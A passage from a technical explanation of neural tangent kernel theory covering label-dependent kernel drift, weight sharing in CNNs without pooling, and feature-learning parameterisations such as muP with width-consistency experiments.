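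How fast the distance moved by the parameters grows with the number of examples depends on the labels. If the labels follow a function that the kernel can represent easily, the distance levels off. If they are random, +1 or −1, the expected squared distance is the sum of the inverse eigenvalues of the kernel matrix. For m examples and diagonal entries of 4, that sum is at least m/4, or 12,500 for 50,000 examples. The usual bound on the kernel's change is proportional to the distance divided by √n, where n is the width, so keeping the bound constant with random labels requires a width at least proportional to the number of examples. Image labels probably lie between the two extremes, since some images are much harder to classify than others.

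Measurements agree with the direction of this effect. In the 2019 experiments by Lee and colleagues, the error of the linear approximation grew with the size of the training set. Larger datasets also move the convolutional Bayesian networks of Seroussi and colleagues further from the NNGP.

### Weight sharing without pooling

Weight sharing has no effect on the infinite CNN-VEC network. The two-pixel images A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1) show what changes at finite width. Let w_c be the filter weight of channel c, and let a_c1 and a_c2 be its output weights at the two pixels. Training on A changes w_c in proportion to a_c1, and the effect of that change on the output for B is proportional to a_c2. Summed over n channels, the tangent kernel between A and B is therefore proportional to

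(1/n) Σ_c a_c1 a_c2 φ′(w_c)².

The output weights at the two pixels start out independent, so the terms have random signs and their average goes to zero as n grows. With ReLU, the average's typical size relative to the hidden layer's contribution to Θ̂(A, A) is √(2/n), or about 1/8 with 128 channels and 1/16 with 512. What the network learns about A therefore carries over to B only weakly and with a random sign. Training can make this transfer reliable by aligning each channel's output weights across positions, but that requires the kernel to change.

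Lee and colleagues tested this by training networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and then shifting or cropping the test images by increasing amounts. A CNN-VEC with 512 channels lost accuracy as fast as an FCN, which has no shared filters. A CNN-VEC with 128 channels and weight decay lost accuracy much more slowly, and CNN-GAP was the most robust. The experiment changed width and weight decay together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

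Lee and colleagues also tested linearised CNN-VEC networks, which have shared filters but a fixed kernel. Averages of 64 of these networks reached about 65% accuracy, close to the 66.8% of NTK regression. The large gains over the kernel came only when Lee and colleagues combined several departures from the theory, and they were largest at a moderate width. This supports their conclusion that convolution without pooling helps mainly in narrower networks that have left the kernel regime.

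### A scaling that preserves feature learning

The factor 1/n that Chizat and colleagues tested in place of 1/√n keeps the kernel changing at infinite width, provided the learning rate is multiplied by n to compensate. For a network with one hidden layer, the two scalings compare as follows:

| Quantity | NTK scaling | Feature-learning scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Factor in front of the sum | 1/√n | 1/n |
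| Learning rate | η | ηn |
| Typical initial output | order 1 | order 1/√n |
| Change in each hidden weight | order 1/√n | order 1 |
| Change in the output | order 1 | order 1 |
| Change in the kernel as n grows | vanishes | does not vanish |

With the new scaling, the derivative with respect to each weight is of order 1/n. The larger learning rate cancels that factor, so every weight moves by an amount of order 1. Each of the n changes contributes about 1/n to the output, so the output still changes by an amount of order 1. The kernel, multiplied by the learning rate's factor of n, is again an average over the hidden units. Each term in that average now changes substantially, so the average generally does too.

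Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, extended this idea to deep networks. They studied a family of parameterisations that differ in how the initial weights, their multipliers and the learning rates depend on width, and proved that each infinite-width limit in this family falls into either a kernel regime or a feature-learning regime. The standard parameterisation is in the kernel regime if its learning rate is inversely proportional to width, as *Tensor Programs VI* (2023) also notes. Yang and Hu's alternative, the Maximal Update Parametrization (μP), lets the features change as much as possible without diverging as the width increases.

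The limit is harder to compute than kernel regression because the kernels change with the data. Theories of it, including one by Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan, describe the units in a layer as independent draws from a distribution that changes during training. Lauditi and colleagues use adaptive kernels to describe the final state of such networks when training includes noise or weight decay.

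Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, tested whether networks of practical size are close to this limit. They trained μP networks of many widths on images and text, mostly without repeating data. Beyond a certain width, the networks had nearly the same loss throughout training:

| Task | Approximate width | Amount of training |
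|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, five million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10 | 128 | one pass through the data |
| ImageNet | 512 | four passes with heavy augmentation |
| Wikitext-103, a collection of text | 4,000 | one pass through the data |

The agreement extended to outputs on individual test examples and to the similarities computed by the hidden layers. On CIFAR-5m, the pre-activations were Gaussian before training and clearly non-Gaussian afterwards, and their distribution after training was nearly the same at every large width. Networks in the NTK parameterisation did not show this consistency.

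Vyas and colleagues used their widest network as a stand-in for the infinite one, so they showed that wide networks agree with each other, not that they match a calculated limit. On ImageNet and text, narrower networks fell behind as training went on, so staying near the widest network's loss required more width the longer the networks trained. An ensemble of narrow networks, averaged over random seeds, still did worse than one wide network. When the networks repeatedly trained on the same 200,000 images, their training losses did not converge even at the largest widths, although their test performance did.

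These networks become more alike as they widen, but their kernels still change during training. Width alone therefore does not guarantee a fixed kernel, and close agreement between networks of different widths is not evidence that K or Θ describes them.
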